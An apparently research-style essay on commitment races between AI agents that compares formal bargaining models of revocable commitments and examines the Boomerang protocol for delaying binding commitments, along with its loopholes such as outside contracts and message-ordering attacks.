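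The stakes in Jena were low. Compared with an equal split, a clash cost the proposer 4 euros and the responder 6. Larger losses could make agents more careful, as the models' reasoning about catastrophe in Chicken suggests, but they would also make any mistakes the agents still made more serious. Since the models in these studies only read about disasters, their caution may not carry over to real ones.

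The laboratory also used a computer to display and enforce each commitment, so commitments were easy to see and impossible to fake. To achieve the same effect, AI agents might have to reveal their strategies or source code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says this may be impractical for commitments that depend on what the other side commits to. Without a similar system, agents may mistake a bluff for a commitment or fail to notice a real one.

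Practice may be the most important difference. The students played 16 times against people drawn from the same group, so each could learn what the others considered normal. Developers could give an agent far more practice before releasing it. But if it practises mainly against copies of itself, it may come to rely heavily on a norm that another developer's agents have never learned.

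## Two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 percent: would a right to withdraw help?

In a research agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk gave an example of how a commitment race could go wrong. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can bind a successor agent to demand 60 percent of it. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same.

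The fifth premise of the race argument was that a power to withdraw would end such clashes and weaken the motive to race. The Center considers a version of this idea in a footnote. Each AI would commit to demanding 60 percent unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. The Center warns that this may not solve the problem, because an AI could reason that if others see it will back down whenever demands clash, they will demand more. It would then prefer to commit without the exception.

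### An exception that others can see

Suppose the resource is worth 100 points and a fight leaves both AIs with nothing. AI X's commitment includes the exception and AI Y's doesn't. X sees the clash, withdraws and gets the remaining 40 points. But if Y knows about the exception in advance, it can lock in a demand for 90 instead of 60, and X will withdraw and get 10.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes an agent that would take full advantage of this. It demands everything if it can prove that the other side's program would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half.

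If both AIs include the exception, both withdraw. Assume that they then split the resource equally. Each AI's choice before the clash looks like this, with X's points first:

| | Y includes the exception | Y leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **X includes the exception** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **X leaves it out** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, in which leaving out the exception corresponds to daring. X does better by leaving it out if Y is more than 80 percent likely to have included it. If AIs without the exception demand 90 percent instead of 60, that threshold falls to 20 percent.

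The warning explains why AIs might not adopt the exception voluntarily, but it also supports making the exception compulsory. If both AIs had to include it, only the top left cell would remain, and neither could exploit the other by being firmer. However, the 50 points in that cell assume an equal split. If the AIs have to bargain again after withdrawing, they still disagree about who should get what.

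### Chicken with a second stage

A mandate might give agents a right to withdraw without requiring them to use it. Suppose Ada and Ben each announce "swerve" or "dare" at the same time. Both then see the announcements, and anyone who announced "dare" may change to "swerve" for free. An announcement of "swerve" is final. With the payoffs used throughout, the first stage is as follows:

| | Ben announces "swerve" | Ben announces "dare" |
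|---|---|---|
| **Ada announces "swerve"** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Ada announces "dare"** | 10, −10 | Each decides whether to withdraw |

If Ben announces "swerve", Ada gets 10 by announcing "dare" and 0 otherwise. If he announces "dare", she gets −10 by announcing "swerve". If she announces "dare" instead, she can still withdraw, which gives her −10 at worst and 0 if he withdraws too. So announcing "dare" is never worse for her and sometimes better. The same is true for Ben, so both announce it.

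The two AIs now have to decide which of them withdraws, with the same payoffs as in the original game, so the right to withdraw only postpones the contest.

In the Center's example, each AI locked in its demand because it couldn't yet see what the other had done. If the right to withdraw lasts longer than it takes to verify the other's action, neither AI is stuck with a demand it made without knowing what the other had done.

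But the other side's announcement may reveal very little, because every driver has reason to announce "dare", whether they will hold firm or withdraw. Two drivers who are each 92 percent sure that the other will swerve can read each other's announcements, remain just as sure, and crash. Even if their beliefs were accurate to begin with, the second stage wouldn't help, because they would still crash in one game out of a hundred.

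If only Ben can withdraw, Ada wins every time, just as she did when only his steering wheel was welded on. Even a small difference in timing can let her win. Suppose both can withdraw, but Ada's right expires at noon and Ben's five minutes later. Ada only has to wait until noon. After that she can't swerve, Ben can see that she can't, and he still has time to save them both. An agent would therefore want its right to expire first, or to waive it. If a mandate allowed waivers, agents could race to waive their rights just as they would have raced to commit.

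### How much the demand matters

In Chicken the size of the demand is fixed, but bargainers can choose how much to demand. If two sides dividing the 100 points from earlier have made the same demand, each can hold firm or withdraw. A side that withdraws alone gets the points the other didn't demand, and if both withdraw they split the points equally. The table gives the rates of holding firm at which neither side can do better by changing its own rate.

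| Each side's demand | Points for withdrawing alone | How often each holds firm | How often they fight | Average points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 30 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 20 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 10 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

When both sides have demanded 60 percent, withdrawing saves 40 points if the other side holds firm, so most sides withdraw. When both have demanded 90, it saves only 10. A free right to withdraw can therefore be quite effective against moderate clashes and nearly useless against extreme ones, even though all the clashes do the same damage. Whether the right reduces fighting depends on whether it also encourages larger demands. Economists have studied this question in several formal models.

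### If withdrawal may turn out to be impossible

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, Crawford (1982) turned Schelling's informal account into a two-stage model. First, two bargainers announce demands simultaneously, neither knowing its own cost of revoking. If the demands clash, each learns its own cost, but not the other's, and chooses whether to hold firm or back down.

In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) works through a simple version. The cost of revoking is either zero or more than the whole sum at stake, so each side will find itself either free to back down or unable to. Suppose each has a one in five chance of being unable to back down. It can then be an equilibrium for each to demand 60 percent and back down if it can, meaning that neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. They deadlock only when neither can back down, which happens 4 percent of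 the time.

Each has a reason to take this risk instead of asking for half. Suppose Ben asks for half and Ada asks for nearly everything. If she turns out to be free to back down, she can accept his offer and get the half she would have had anyway. If she is stuck and he is free, which happens 16 percent of the time, he gives in and she gets nearly everything. She loses her half only if both are stuck. She therefore gains about 50 points four times as often as she loses 50.

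This works whenever the chance of being stuck is below one half, and every equilibrium in that range carries some risk of deadlock. Above one half, Ada would lose her 50 points more often than she gained 50, and the bargainers may be able to settle on compatible demands. But there is also a bad equilibrium in this range. If the chance of being stuck is 90 percent, both may demand 95 percent of the sum and deadlock 81 percent of the time.

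These results only partially support the fifth premise. Deadlock can become rare if agents are able to withdraw in most cases. But an agent that expects to be able to withdraw also has less to fear from making a greedy demand, and it may occasionally find that it can't withdraw.

### Who gains from being able to leave cheaply?

Deadlock is possible in Crawford's model because the costs of revoking a demand are uncertain. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, removes this uncertainty. Each bargainer announces the share it wants and can later accept less at a known cost. If the demands clash, the model divides the sum using the Nash solution, taking into account the costs of backing down.

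Under certain assumptions about these costs, the game has one equilibrium, in which each bargainer's share rises with its own marginal revoking cost, the added cost of conceding slightly more. A bargainer with a high marginal cost gains less from conceding, so a settlement has to leave it with a larger share.

A developer whose agents could withdraw cheaply would therefore be at a disadvantage against one whose agents had to pay more to withdraw or could not withdraw at all. If a mandate let each platform set its own withdrawal fee, platforms might compete to charge the most. If agents paid the fees to their own developers, a high fee could strengthen an agent's position without costing the developer anything.

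### Commitments that fail at random

In Crawford's and Muthoo's models, a bargainer who can back down chooses whether to do so. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, instead assume that each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability, *q*. If the attempt fails, the bargainer is not bound by its demand, whatever that demand was. Attempting to commit slightly reduces the bargainer's payoff.

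When *q* is less than 1, their analysis leaves only one outcome, in which both sides attempt to commit to taking everything. The two sides fight whenever both attempts succeed, which happens with probability *q*².

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of conflict | Average points each, before the cost | Gain from trying if the other side tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5 | 12.5 |
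| 10% | 1% | 49.5 | 4.5 |

The last two columns show why a chance of failure makes both sides try, assuming that bargainers who are both free split 100 points equally. Suppose Ben has attempted to commit to taking everything, with a 90 percent chance of success. If he succeeds, Ada gets nothing whether or not she has committed. Her choice matters only in the other 10 percent of cases, when she gets all 100 points if she has committed and half of them if she is free. So she tries, as long as she has to give up less than 4.5 points to make the attempt. Ben reasons the same way, and each ends up with an average of 9.5 points instead of the 50 they would have had from an equal split.

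If *q* is exactly 1 and Ben commits, Ada gets nothing whether or not she tries to commit too. Trying would lose her points, so she is better off not trying. There are therefore two possible outcomes in which one side takes everything and the other doesn't resist. In a third, both sides choose at random whether to commit. If each attempt takes 1 point from the side that makes it, each side commits 98 percent of the time, and they fight in about 96 percent of cases. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), an earlier version of this analysis, concluded that a very unequal relationship of authority was the only viable alternative to damaging conflict.

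Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, argues that bargainers won't make moderate commitments. A bargainer who would get 50 points by staying flexible should never give up anything to commit to 50 or less. Once both sides have ruled this out, every remaining commitment is a demand for more than half, so any two commitments clash. A demand for 60 therefore succeeds only against a flexible opponent, and a demand for 100 would succeed against that opponent too. The bargainer does better by demanding 100 with a probability of 60 percent and staying flexible otherwise than by demanding 60. Against a flexible opponent, this yields an average of 80 points, 60 from the demand and 20 from staying flexible.

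Chlaß and Miettinen found that most of the students in Jena committed to roughly half, far from this prediction, although they were playing a somewhat different game. Pei offers one reason why real bargainers might be more moderate. In Pei's model, two players bargain repeatedly, and the last division they agreed on becomes the default if neither commits. If they are patient and the act of committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. Giving in to a greedy demand is less attractive because it sets a precedent for later rounds.

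Players in Pei's model can't withdraw from a commitment within a period, yet some equilibria avoid conflict, so irrevocable commitments don't always lead to it. But these are only one class of equilibria, and they need a continuing relationship, whereas AI agents that meet once have no precedent to protect.

### Commitments that wear off

A commitment may also lapse after a while. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let two negotiators bargain with no deadline. Their commitments decay at random, and a negotiator whose commitment has decayed can make a new one. The two begin with incompatible commitments and reach an agreement when one of these decays.

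The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other's commitment to decay first. Faster decay shortens the wait and makes the eventual terms more equal. If each commitment has a 10 percent chance of decaying in any round, at least one will decay in 19 percent of rounds, and agreement takes a little over five rounds on average. If the chance is 50 percent, agreement takes less than one and a half rounds on average. Making commitments temporary reduces the damage here, but it doesn't stop both sides from opening with incompatible demands.

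Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, found that bargainers who take turns making offers agree immediately if every commitment lapses at the end of each round. In their model, both bargainers may start each round by committing to reject anything below some share. Committing slightly reduces a bargainer's payoff, and the reduction grows with the share.

The proposer has no reason to commit, because it can choose what to offer. The responder commits to the largest share that the proposer would give up rather than wait for another round. The proposer offers exactly that share, and the bargaining ends. The proposer gets about 47 percent and the responder about 53 percent if there are many possible rounds, commitment costs are very low, and each round of waiting reduces the value by 10 percent.

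Nobody in this model withdraws a commitment halfway through a round. The bargainers agree immediately because they know when the commitments will end and who will make the next offer. Miettinen and Perea note that the bargainers would lose some of the surplus if they expected commitments to bind in later rounds. This suggests that a mandate with a fixed expiry date could work better than one that lets commitments lapse unpredictably. But the AIs that each locked in 60 percent hadn't agreed on an order of moves, so the result applies to them only if a platform could impose one.

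### Known costs and immediate agreement

Agents might also keep the option to withdraw. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) analyses this case. If the two sides' demands clash, each can hold firm or accept the other's offer. Accepting carries a revoking cost that rises with the size of the concession, and everyone knows this cost before making a demand.

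If the bargainers choose their demands without randomising, every equilibrium has compatible demands, because incompatible demands always leave at least one bargainer worse off than if it had accepted the other's offer at the start. Either both hold firm and get nothing, or one backs down and takes an avoidable loss, so a bargainer who foresees a clash will ask for less.

A known penalty for backing down also discourages extreme demands. Suppose a player loses one point for each point conceded, and Ada is expected to get 90 of 100 points and Ben 10. If Ben demands 30 instead, the demands exceed the total by 20. Backing down would give Ben 10 points minus a penalty of 20, so he is better off with a deadlock. Backing down would give Ada 70 points minus the same penalty, which leaves her with 50. Ada's demand left Ben so little that his commitment to 30 is credible, while hers to 90 is not,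 so she gives in.

If they were expected to get 60 and 40, this wouldn't work. Ben would have to demand more than 80 to make backing down worse for him than a deadlock, and Ada would then prefer a deadlock too. So a 60–40 division can last.

These first models allow only one round of demands. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) lets the bargainers make new demands after each deadlock. They still agree immediately if they know each other well enough that they never follow a plan when another would be better for both. Strangers may start with extreme demands and gradually soften them. The table applies Dutta's formulas to bargainers who lose 10 percent of the value with each round of delay.

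| Cost per point conceded (Ada, Ben) | Ada's possible share | Longest possible delay between strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 8–92% | None |
| 1, 1 | 33–67% | 3 rounds |
| 10, 10 | 48–52% | 17 rounds |
| 1, 10 | 8–17% | 6 rounds |

Letting the AIs withdraw at little loss has a clear advantage here. When conceding loses an AI only a tenth of a point, strangers can't sustain a long standoff, because either could make a slightly lower demand and get the other to give in. When it loses 10 points, they might wait 17 rounds, losing about five sixths of the value.

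The disadvantage is that a small penalty for withdrawing leaves the terms almost entirely open. Ada could get anything from 8 to 92 percent, depending on what she and Ben expect. In an equilibrium their expectations match, so they make compatible demands, but Dutta's models don't explain how two AIs unfamiliar with each other would come to share those expectations. Large penalties on both sides narrow the range to nearly equal shares. The last row shows Muthoo's handicap. Ada gets at most 17 percent if her penalty for conceding is a tenth of Ben's.

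### Costs that become known only after the clash

Revoking costs are sometimes uncertain when people make their demands but publicly known by the time they decide whether to back down. Dutta's example is the 2011 dispute over an Indian anti-corruption bill between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government. At first neither side knew whom the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare would disappoint a huge following by backing down and that the government had less to lose. The government eventually gave way.

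Dutta shows that making costs public isn't enough to prevent deadlock in the version where the cost is either zero or prohibitive. Both sides may still demand everything, even if they know that they will face the same cost. If the cost turns out to be zero, one of them backs down, but which one doesn't depend on who demanded more, so neither has a reason to moderate its demand.

The results change when intermediate costs are possible and each side observes the costs with a very small error. If both face the same cost and don't randomise their demands, they never deadlock. When their demands clash and one side backs down, it is the side that asked for clearly more. Its demand leaves the other side less to gain by conceding, and it can still back down itself. Each side therefore wants to ask for slightly less than the other, and they undercut each other until their demands are compatible.

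If each side faces a separate cost of withdrawing, Dutta can rule out deadlock only when high costs are likely enough. A mandate that kept these costs low would not meet that condition.

### What a leaky mandate would resemble

The models differ mainly in whether a greedier demand makes a commitment less likely to succeed. It can when agents choose whether to withdraw and know how much they would lose by doing so, because a greedy demand can leave the other side with nothing to gain by conceding. If commitments instead fail at random, an agent that demands everything is as likely to remain committed as one that demands slightly more than half, so it has no reason to ask for less. The chance of failure also protects it if the other side has committed too.

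A revocability mandate that works only some of the time would resemble the second case. A platform might detect most irrevocable commitments but miss some. A court might release an agent from a contract or enforce it, depending on the judge. A human overseer might be asleep when the deadlock occurs. In all three examples, an agent could try to bind itself without knowing whether it would succeed.

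Such a mandate could still help a lot. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, reducing the success rate of commitment attempts from 90 to 10 percent reduces conflict from 81 to 1 percent. But a weak mandate that blocked only one attempt in ten would leave the conflict rate at 81 percent. It could even cause conflict where perfectly reliable commitments would have led one side to give way, because that side would now have a reason to fight back.

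Even a small chance that a commitment will fail can determine who gets what. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur studies commitments that hardly ever bind and asks why politicians announce positions that few observers believe. The example is the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras, who insisted in May 2015 that the government would not back down on pensions or labour reform. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of the government's red lines, in return for an €86 billion rescue package.

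In the model, both sides try to commit to slightly incompatible proposals and then almost always compromise. Their proposals influence the compromise, and the side whose commitments are more likely to bind gets more. The split depends on how the two probabilities compare, even when both are tiny. In the simplest case, where both sides care only about their shares and compromise halfway between their proposals, a side that is three times as likely as the other to be bound gets three quarters.

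This result is discouraging for a mandate. Suppose one developer's agents evade the rule three times in a thousand and another's once in a thousand. Conflict would be very rare, but the first developer's agents could still get three quarters of what they bargained over. Each developer would therefore have a reason to let its agents evade the rule slightly more often than its rivals' agents did. The result assumes that both sides know these rates, so secret evasion wouldn't bring the same benefit. But developers might then want their agents' evasions to become known.

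Unreliable commitments can cause more trouble when several parties must agree. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study groups of three or more whose commitments sometimes have a "loophole" that frees them. If everyone must consent, some equilibria always involve delay, and efficient ones exist only if commitments are reliable enough and the group is small enough. If the group can proceed without unanimous consent, all the equilibria they consider are efficient, because members who demand too much risk being left out. For a platform where many AI agents bargain together, changing the voting rule might therefore help more than making commitments slightly easier to escape.

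### A fee that deters greed can also trap the greedy

These comparisons favour a withdrawal right that agents can't waive, with a penalty for using it that is public and the same for everyone. They also suggest that the penalty shouldn't be zero, since a known penalty helps to discourage extreme demands. But nearly all the models assume that the two sides correctly anticipate each other's strategies. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops this assumption, because AIs may have inaccurate beliefs about each other's commitments. The assumption also fails in the Center's example, where neither AI expected the clash.

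A withdrawal fee makes a mistaken clash harder to escape. Suppose both AIs have demanded 60 of the 100 points, so an AI that withdraws has to concede 20. It keeps 40 points if withdrawal is free and 20 if the fee is one point for each point conceded. If the fee is two points for each point conceded, it keeps nothing, so withdrawing is no better than fighting.

| Fee per point conceded | Largest equal demands from which withdrawing still pays |
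|---|---|
| None | Just under 100 |
| 0.5 | Just under 75 |
| 1 | Just under 67 |
| 2 | Just under 60 |

A fee high enough to make agents cautious when they understand each other could therefore lock them into a fight when they don't. Letting agents withdraw for free until each has had time to verify the other's demand could reduce this risk. Agents might still hold out until the free period ended, hoping that the other side would withdraw first, but they would at least know each other's demands before the fee applied.

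## The Boomerang protocol: a compulsory delay before commitments bind

A period of free withdrawal gives both sides time to notice a clash, but it doesn't settle which of them should give way. Filip Sondej tried to solve both problems in *Boomerang*, posted on 30 May 2023. He proposed that every commitment stay tentative for a fixed time, and that whoever committed later is supposed to back down. The name comes from a version of the game of Chicken in which a driver throws out the steering wheel, it flies back like a boomerang, and the driver gets one last chance to catch it.

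### The system and its four rules

The protocol needs a shared system on which agents make their commitments. Sondej suggests either the Ethereum network, a public record that many computers keep jointly and that can carry out contracts automatically, or a powerful international body. Everyone must accept the system's record of when each agent published its commitment. Committing there must also be cheaper, easier or more credible than committing elsewhere, because agents could still make commitments outside the system that the protocol forbids. Sondej considers this the hardest part of the proposal.

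The system enforces four rules:

1. A commitment binds only after a fixed period, which nobody can shorten.
2. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and it opens the seal afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other agent's period ends first.
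4. An agent whose period ends later may offer to let an earlier agent's decision depend on its own. The earlier agent may decline.

The seal is a salted hash. The agent adds a random string, the salt, to its decision and submits a short code computed from both, which nobody can turn back into the decision. If the agent hashed the decision alone, an opponent could compute the codes for "keep" and "withdraw" and see which one the agent had sent. When the agent later reveals the decision and the salt, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. Cryptographers call this a commitment scheme, and Lin, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2007) compare it to a sealed envelope.

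### Alice and Bob

In Sondej's version of Chicken, a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 10. A driver who swerves hits a shrubbery and loses 20, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. Swerving is bad enough that daring is the better gamble whenever the chance that the other driver dares is below 27 percent. The drivers have three minutes before they might collide, and commitments stay tentative for one minute.

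| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to dare |
| 0:02 | Bob hasn't yet seen hers and publishes the same commitment |
| 0:53 | Bob submits a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't |
| 0:55 | Alice submits a sealed decision to keep her commitment |
| 1:01 | Alice's tentative period ends |
| 1:02 | Bob's tentative period ends |
| 1:04 | Bob opens his decision |
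| 1:07 | Alice opens hers, so her commitment binds, Bob's lapses and he swerves |

Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20. If they had thrown out ordinary steering wheels at 0:01 and 0:02, both would have lost 100. Bob sealed his decision before Alice did, but only the times of publication count.

Bob could have refused to withdraw, hoping that Alice would lose her nerve. The table shows his payoffs, assuming that any driver who withdraws will swerve.

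| Bob's sealed decision | Alice keeps her commitment | Alice withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, whatever Alice does | −100 | 10 |
| Withdraw only if Alice keeps hers | −20 | 10 |
| Withdraw, whatever Alice does | −20 | −20 |

The middle row is never worse for Bob than the others. Alice can work this out, so she expects him to choose it. She then gets 10 if she keeps her commitment and −20 if she withdraws. This improves on a bare right to withdraw, which left both sides playing Chicken again. Sondej adds that once everyone expects the first driver to dare and the second to make a conditional decision, a driver who departs from this pattern only hurts themselves.

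### The races that the rules prevent

Each rule closes off a new race. The fixed period prevents a race to waive the right to withdraw.

Sealing the decisions prevents a race to announce them. Suppose Bob could prove at 0:10 that he would never withdraw. Alice could still withdraw until 1:01, so she would have to give way even though she had published first. Under the protocol, if Bob shows her his decision early, she can cancel his commitment. The timing of an agent's sealed message can also hint at its decision, since an agent that seals its decision immediately has probably decided to keep its commitment. Sondej therefore suggests requiring agents to wait a while before submitting their decisions.

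Sondej also considered a version without seals. When the period ended, the system would generate a random number that the final decision had to include, so nobody could make a valid decision in advance. But Bob might then rush to send a decision to dare, hoping it would reach Alice before she decided. To prevent this, the system would have to withhold his number until she had decided. On a busy network where any two commitments might clash, every agent would have to wait for those ahead of it.

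The order of publication matters because conditional decisions are restricted. If Alice could also decide to withdraw unless Bob did, each decision would depend on the other and neither driver would have priority. Alice benefits from being unable to react to Bob, just as she would if she were driving blindfolded.

### Paying Alice to stop

With only the first three rules, the drivers avoid a crash, but Bob still hits the shrubbery because of a commitment Alice made after one second's thought. Sondej added the fourth rule so that the drivers could find a better outcome.

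In the second version of the example, Bob realises at 0:37 that they could both stop. He would declare Alice the tougher driver and pay her 1, leaving her with 11 instead of 10 and him with −1 instead of −20. He publishes a commitment to do this if she withdraws hers, and lets her decision depend on whether he keeps this new commitment. At 0:53 he seals the same decision about his original commitment as before. At 0:55 Alice seals a decision to withdraw her commitment if he keeps his new one. They open these decisions at 1:04 and 1:07. Bob's new commitment stays tentative until 1:37, so at 1:31 he seals a decision to keep it, and he opens that decision at 1:39. His new commitment then binds, Alice's lapses, and both cars stop.

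Without the fourth rule Alice couldn't safely accept. She would have to withdraw first, and Bob could then keep his commitment to dare.

The example has a small flaw. Bob's decision at 0:53 withdraws his commitment to dare only if Alice keeps hers. When she withdraws hers, he is committed both to daring and to stopping. He could fix this by also withdrawing his commitment to dare if his new promise takes effect, but agents under time pressure might make similar drafting mistakes with worse results.

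Bargaining also recreates the ultimatum game. Bob has offered Alice only 1 of the 20 that stopping would save the two drivers together. She can decline and wait for a better offer, but time may run out before he makes one. Sondej suggests a deadline for offers and a short wait before anyone may decline one, so that both sides know which offer is final. That could prevent a deal from failing by accident, but it gives Bob a reason to wait until the deadline to make his offer. *MEV in Multiple Concurrent Proposer Blockchains* (2025) analyses a similar problem in financial trading, where a fixed deadline leads one trader to send an order just before it and a faster trader to wait and respond.

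Longer chains of offers could also make decisions depend on themselves. As a simple remedy, an agent that lets an earlier commitment depend on its own could give up its right to depend on anything in between. Sondej wasn't sure this would be enough in complicated cases.

### "If I came second, I swerve"

Sondej acknowledges that a much simpler remedy might work in Chicken. Each driver could commit to daring with the exception "If I came second, I swerve". Once they knew who had committed first, exactly one would swerve, and they would need no tentative period or sealed decisions. This exception is better than withdrawing whenever demands clash, because an agent that gives way only to earlier commitments can't be exploited by someone making a larger demand later.

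"Second" is hard to define because an agent writing the exception would have to know in advance every commitment that others might make and which would conflict with its own. That is easy when the only choices are to swerve or dare, but harder in the dispute over computing time. There, the Nash AI might make an exception for "anyone who claimed these 50 hours first", which could fail to cover an AI that had published only a general principle of fairness.

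Under Boomerang, agents can examine the commitments others have actually made and look for clashes before their own become binding. This is the best argument for a compulsory delay, especially when many parties commit at about the same time. The delay works only if it is long enough for agents to find the clashes, and Sondej proposes no way to set its length outside the example.

### One race remains

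Sondej wanted a single race at the start, after which an agent's speed would no longer matter. But the protocol could make that race more intense. In the ordinary game, a driver who thinks there is more than a 27 percent chance that the other has already committed has reason to hold back. Under Boomerang, a driver can publish a commitment immediately and withdraw it later without penalty, so there is no reason to hesitate.

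The first agent to publish also has little reason to make a modest demand. If two AIs used the protocol to divide 100 points, the first could demand 95, and the second would do better by withdrawing and taking 5 than by fighting. An agent might even publish demands on the day the system opened that covered everyone it could ever meet. Boomerang therefore supports only half of the race argument's fifth premise, because it gives agents a way out of clashes but doesn't weaken their motive to race.

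A lottery to order commitments published at about the same time would reduce the reward for speed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is Money*, warn that when blockchains order messages at random, people submit many copies to improve their chances. They propose a lottery weighted by each participant's bid, which prevents this but favours those willing to pay more. A plain lottery would have to limit each agent to one entry, but Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, doubt that identity checks are practical, because software agents can pose as several participants more easily than people can.

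Existing blockchains are also poor at recording which message came first. According to Chen, Zheng and colleagues, many of them put the highest bidder first, and no system based on arrival times guarantees that an earlier message will be placed before a later one. Feng, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Causal Overtaking in Fair Transaction Ordering*, show how to exploit this. A few dishonest computers in the network see a message and have programs in several places send identical copies of a response. Different copies reach different honest computers before the original message does, so the combined record puts the response first. In simulations with 101 computers, this worked in 79.1 percent of cases using one set of measured internet delays and 89.8 percent using another. Feng and colleagues also proved that a genuine earlier message and a disguised response can leave identical receipts.

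Bob could use this trick to read Alice's commitment and still get his own recorded first. That would be unfair to Alice, but it wouldn't cause a crash as long as both accepted the record, because Alice would believe that she was second. A crash becomes likely if they dispute the order and each still believes that they were first when they have to decide.

Agents may also attack the record of commitments. Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete for the first move, for example by flooding the network with traffic so that others' commitments don't arrive. Whoever decides the order of the commitments can also read them and insert another ahead of them.

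### An agent that refuses to withdraw

A ruthless Bob might refuse to withdraw so that future opponents will give way to him. He loses 80 by refusing, since he gets −100 instead of −20. If his reputation then makes opponents who committed first withdraw, he gets 10 instead of −20 each time he commits second, so he recovers the loss after three such games.

Sondej suggests making all agents anonymous, or erasing the identity of any agent that behaves ruthlessly, but sees problems with both. Full anonymity would also destroy the good reputations that help agents cooperate. If only ruthless agents lost their identities, a new identity would signal ruthlessness and might frighten opponents as much as the old one did.

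Another problem, which Sondej doesn't discuss, is that some agents refuse to withdraw because they are trying to discourage greed. If Alice publishes a demand for 95 points, Bob would refuse nearly half the time under Yudkowsky's rule. The system would detect only that he came second and didn't back down, so a measure against ruthlessness would punish him too.

### Making a decision credible early

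The rule against revealing decisions has a loophole. Bob could announce that he will never withdraw, then give his private key to a proxy and pay it to seal and submit that decision in his name. If the proxy keeps the salt secret, nobody can prove what the sealed decision is, so nobody can cancel his commitment. But if Alice knows the proxy is reliable, she will believe Bob and may withdraw. Sondej had no solution and asked readers how to defeat such proxies.

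Bob may not even need a trusted proxy. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), which studies vote buying in online organisations, describes secure hardware that holds a key and permits only agreed uses of it, and includes a demonstration on existing hardware. *Liquefaction* (2024) mentions a possible defence, in which someone proves that they know a secret and that nobody else restricts how they use it. A system could demand this proof for every key and salt, though that would add another layer of cryptography to an already complicated protocol.

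Even a perfect seal on Bob's message doesn't hide his program. If Alice can read the program and see that he will dare whatever she does, she knows his decision before he submits it. One commenter who defended the protocol made an exception for this case, saying that Bob would have no reason to dare unless he had some other way to commit, such as being verifiably updateless when Alice isn't.

### Committing somewhere else

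Another commenter doubted that the protocol applied to any real commitment race. People commit through public announcements, contracts with third parties, or by not bringing the money. An agent that committed first would prefer one of these to a commitment it could be talked out of.

The commenter defending Boomerang replied that the first agent loses nothing by using it, because nobody can force Alice to withdraw and her commitment binds while Bob can still withdraw his. This is right about Alice, but Bob has a strong reason to commit outside the protocol. Suppose that at 0:10 he signs an outside contract that makes him pay 100 if he swerves, and shows it to Alice. Swerving would now leave him with −120, which is worse than a crash. Alice can still withdraw until 1:01, and she should, because the delay meant to prevent an accident has let Bob commit to not swerving before her own commitment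 binds.

Any penalty over 80 would have the same effect. Bob could formally comply with the protocol by publishing a revocable commitment and separately betting that he won't revoke it. A rule that only required a right of withdrawal wouldn't cover this, so regulators would also have to look for outside penalties on using that right.

*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies side contracts, which are automated contracts that agents set up to act for them in another game. It compares two contracts for online sales that do mostly the same thing. Under one, a seller can use a side contract to force the buyer to reject goods that have arrived and so lose a deposit, while the other is safe. The paper gives an efficient way to check for such attacks in two-player games where both players see every move, but shows that the problem is intractable in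 general. The efficient check doesn't cover Boomerang, because Boomerang's decisions are sealed.

Agents can also commit without contracts. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists reputation, delegation to a central authority and hardware as other ways to do so. The system's own operators may also be vulnerable. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) describes attackers who commit first to a threat, making it more profitable for some of the network's participants to go along with the attackers than to follow the network's rules.

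Sondej's main answer is to make the official system so convenient that everybody uses it because everybody else does. The system could start with a few of the most important players, and participants could penalise anyone who commits elsewhere. In the example, an outside commitment improves Bob's result from −20 to 10, so the penalty would have to exceed 30, or 60 if the system caught only half the offenders. Sondej expects penalties to work better against clearly defined devices, such as automated contracts, than against agents that stake their reputations. Punishing offenders also burdens whoever does it, and each participant would rather leave it to the others.

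Sondej also recommends adopting the protocol early, before agents know which of them it would favour, because agents that already had an advantage would oppose it. These are all suggestions for future work, and *Boomerang* doesn't test them. When the commenter pressed Sondej on outside commitments, Sondej conceded that a dominant system would need "a crazy amount of cooperation".

How much cooperation Boomerang needs depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes shared environments, where several organisations accept common rules, from open ones with no central authority. A marketplace could make Boomerang a condition of entry and expel agents that it caught making outside commitments, but on the open internet nobody could expel them.

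## Binding promises that prevent conflict: what a mandate could cost

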